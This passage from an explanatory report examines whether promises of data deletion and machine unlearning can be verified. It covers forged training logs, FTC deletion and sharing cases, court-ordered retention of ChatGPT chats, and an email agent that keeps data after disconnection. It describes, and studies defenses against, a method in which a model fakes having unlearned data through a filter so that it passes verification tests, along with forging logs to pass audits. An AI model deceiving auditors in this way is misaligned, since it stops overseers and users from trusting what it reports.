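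*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> − *η* × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g*<sub>b</sub>) / *b*

The number *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has only one weight, and a batch contains two records, Anna's with a gradient of 4 and another person's with a gradient of 2. The average gradient is 3. Two other people's records, with gradients of 1 and 5, have the same average and would change the weight by the same amount. So no one can tell from the new weight whether Anna's record was in the batch.

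Real models have far more weights, which makes a match harder to find, but Thudi and colleagues looked for close matches by trying many random batches. A company could use such matches to forge a training log, leaving the model unchanged but replacing every logged batch that contains Anna's record with one that has nearly the same effect. The forged steps might pass an audit, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so an auditor who repeats each step has to allow a small error. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the most a company can credibly claim is that it followed a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check that it did.

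Later work suggests that forging a log is harder than this. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results of a training step vary when it is repeated honestly. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor who set a strict error limit would catch them. An exact forgery would still have to consist of valid records, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding these may be computationally infeasible.

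*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless somebody has engineered the data for that purpose. This is less reassuring about fraud than about coincidence, because a dishonest company would engineer the data. Together, the replies make a full training log better evidence than Thudi and colleagues feared, but they don't help an auditor who has only the weights.

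Testing the model's answers is also unreliable. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, left a model unchanged and added a filter that recognizes the records a person wants removed and answers as a model would if it had never seen them. This deceived tests based on answers almost every time. They propose comparing the internal activity of the original and the supposedly unlearned model, which detected nearly all of these deceptions in their experiments. But the auditor needs access to both models and has to trust the software that runs them.

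*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes training a language model so that its responses let an auditor tell forgotten records from retained ones. Ordinary users must not see this signal, because it could reveal whose data the company had used. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a company carried out the unlearning, and includes defenses against two known ways of forging training batches. Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only one model, and the company could still have the original records on a server or an older copy of the model in storage.

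### What the FTC found behind four promises

The FTC can demand documents and testimony that no outside test would produce. Four of its cases concern promises about deletion or sharing:

| Company | Promise | What the FTC alleged | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, maker of a photo storage app | Deactivating an account deletes its photos | It deleted no deactivated user's photos until at least October 2019 | Delete the photos, and any facial recognition models developed with users' photos |
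| Amazon, for Alexa | Users can delete their recordings and location data | It deleted them in some places but kept transcripts and location data in others | Pay $25 million; stop using data that customers asked it to delete to build or improve products |
| Flo Health, maker of a period-tracking app | Health data stays private and serves only to run the app | It sent health data to marketing and analytics services | Notify users; tell recipients to destroy the data; have its privacy practices reviewed independently |
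| GoodRx, a prescription discount service | It never shares health information with advertisers | It shared such data with advertising companies for years | Pay $1.5 million; never share health data for advertising; tell recipients to delete it |

All four cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. Amazon denied breaking the law, according to ZDNET, and GoodRx denied wrongdoing, according to MedCity News.

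The two deletion cases show how much an outsider can miss. Everalbum told some customers that closing an account would "permanently delete all photos and videos stored on your account." The company kept the photos, but users lost access to them, as they would have if the photos had been deleted. The FTC warned other businesses that hiding data from customers while keeping it does not count as deletion.

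In Amazon's case, the FTC could trace when the company learned of the problem. Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was keeping location data users had tried to delete, first took corrective action in September 2019, and had the problem fully under control only in early 2022. For those four years, Amazon's staff knew that the delete button was a false description of what the software did.

Sharing is sometimes easier to see from outside. According to MedCity News, the allegations against Flo surfaced two years before the settlement, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the app was sending data to Facebook. The FTC (2021) also named Google, AppsFlyer and Flurry as recipients of health data from millions of users.

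GoodRx had promised its users never to share their health or other personal data with advertisers or other third parties, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines GoodRx $1.5 Million for Unauthorized Disclosure of Health Information* (2023). The FTC alleged that GoodRx uploaded users' email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them healthcare advertisements. A company can upload such a list from its own computers, and a recording of network traffic from a customer's phone would not show that upload.

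The remedies create new claims that need checking. The FTC can read the letters in which Flo told other companies to destroy the health data, but the evidence of whether they did is on those companies' servers. Everalbum's order required the company to delete whole models, which avoided the problem of unlearning. The company also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC agreed to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. That report is also a self-description, but a company has more reason to be truthful when each violation of the order can cost it up to $43,280.

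The FTC is now using these powers on AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not show that either company broke a promise.

### The deleted chats OpenAI had to keep

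A company can also fail to delete data because a court forbids deletion. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted it as possible evidence in their copyright lawsuits. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, but under the order it had to keep deleted chats from consumer accounts indefinitely. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

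OpenAI had reserved the right to keep data for legal reasons, so its policy was not strictly false. But deleted chats disappeared from users' screens as usual, and only the court documents and OpenAI's announcement revealed that copies remained.

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the company returned to its normal deletion schedule. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved for the lawsuits. The same delete button therefore had a different effect in July 2025 than it did that October.

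If a service never stores prompts, there is much less data that a court can order it to preserve. This is one advantage of the attested systems described earlier, as long as their software works as promised.

### Agents that remember, and access that users revoke

A personal AI agent can hold far more user data than a chatbot, because users connect it to their email, calendar and files. It may copy messages to search them quickly, and save facts about the user for later tasks. Disconnecting the agent from an email account stops it from fetching new messages but does not delete the copies it already has.

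Instinct is a personal assistant that can connect to a user's Gmail, calendar and documents. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes disconnecting Google and deleting the data already collected as separate steps. Users can revoke Instinct's Google access in the settings or by asking the agent. To remove what it has already collected from Google, they can request deletion or delete their Instinct account. A user who only disconnects could easily assume that this also deletes the data.

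At least one user seems to have discovered the difference by accident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists an August 2026 incident in which Instinct reportedly summarized an AI product founder's emails after the founder had disconnected its Google access. The entry describes these as retained emails. If that is right, the incident is consistent with the company's policy and does not show that Instinct was still reading the inbox.

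A user can test for both problems with planted data. Before disconnecting the agent, they send themselves an email about an invented "Project Marigold", and afterwards they send one about "Project Heron". They then ask the agent about both, without having mentioned either to it before:

| What the agent knows | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Project Heron | It can still reach new mail, through this connection or another route |
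| Only Project Marigold | It kept a copy or a summary of the earlier mail |
| Neither | Undecidable, since the company may have stored the email where the agent no longer looks |

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence in every case, like the companion Lita's account of its memory. The user can check access without relying on the agent's maker, because Google controls the connection and lists the apps that have access in the user's account settings, but no such independent record exists for deletion.

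Current promises about retention also come with exceptions that somebody who reads only the label on the delete button would not expect. *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Google keeps conversations with its Gemini assistant for 72 hours even if the user has turned off activity saving. If a human reviewer has already selected a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it, although it no longer links the chat to the account.

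Instinct trains AI models on some of what users tell it unless they opt out, though it promises not to train on data received from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. The opt-out applies only to future training, and the company can still use data it has flagged for safety review. It also says it may keep using models it trained before the user opted out, so it doesn't have to prove that those models no longer retain the user's data.

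Deletion is easier to check if an agent's maker stores the agent's memory on the user's own computer, because the user can then read the files, delete them and confirm that they are gone. But if the model runs on a company's servers, the agent still has to send it the relevant memories with each request, and the user again has to rely on that company's promise not to keep them.
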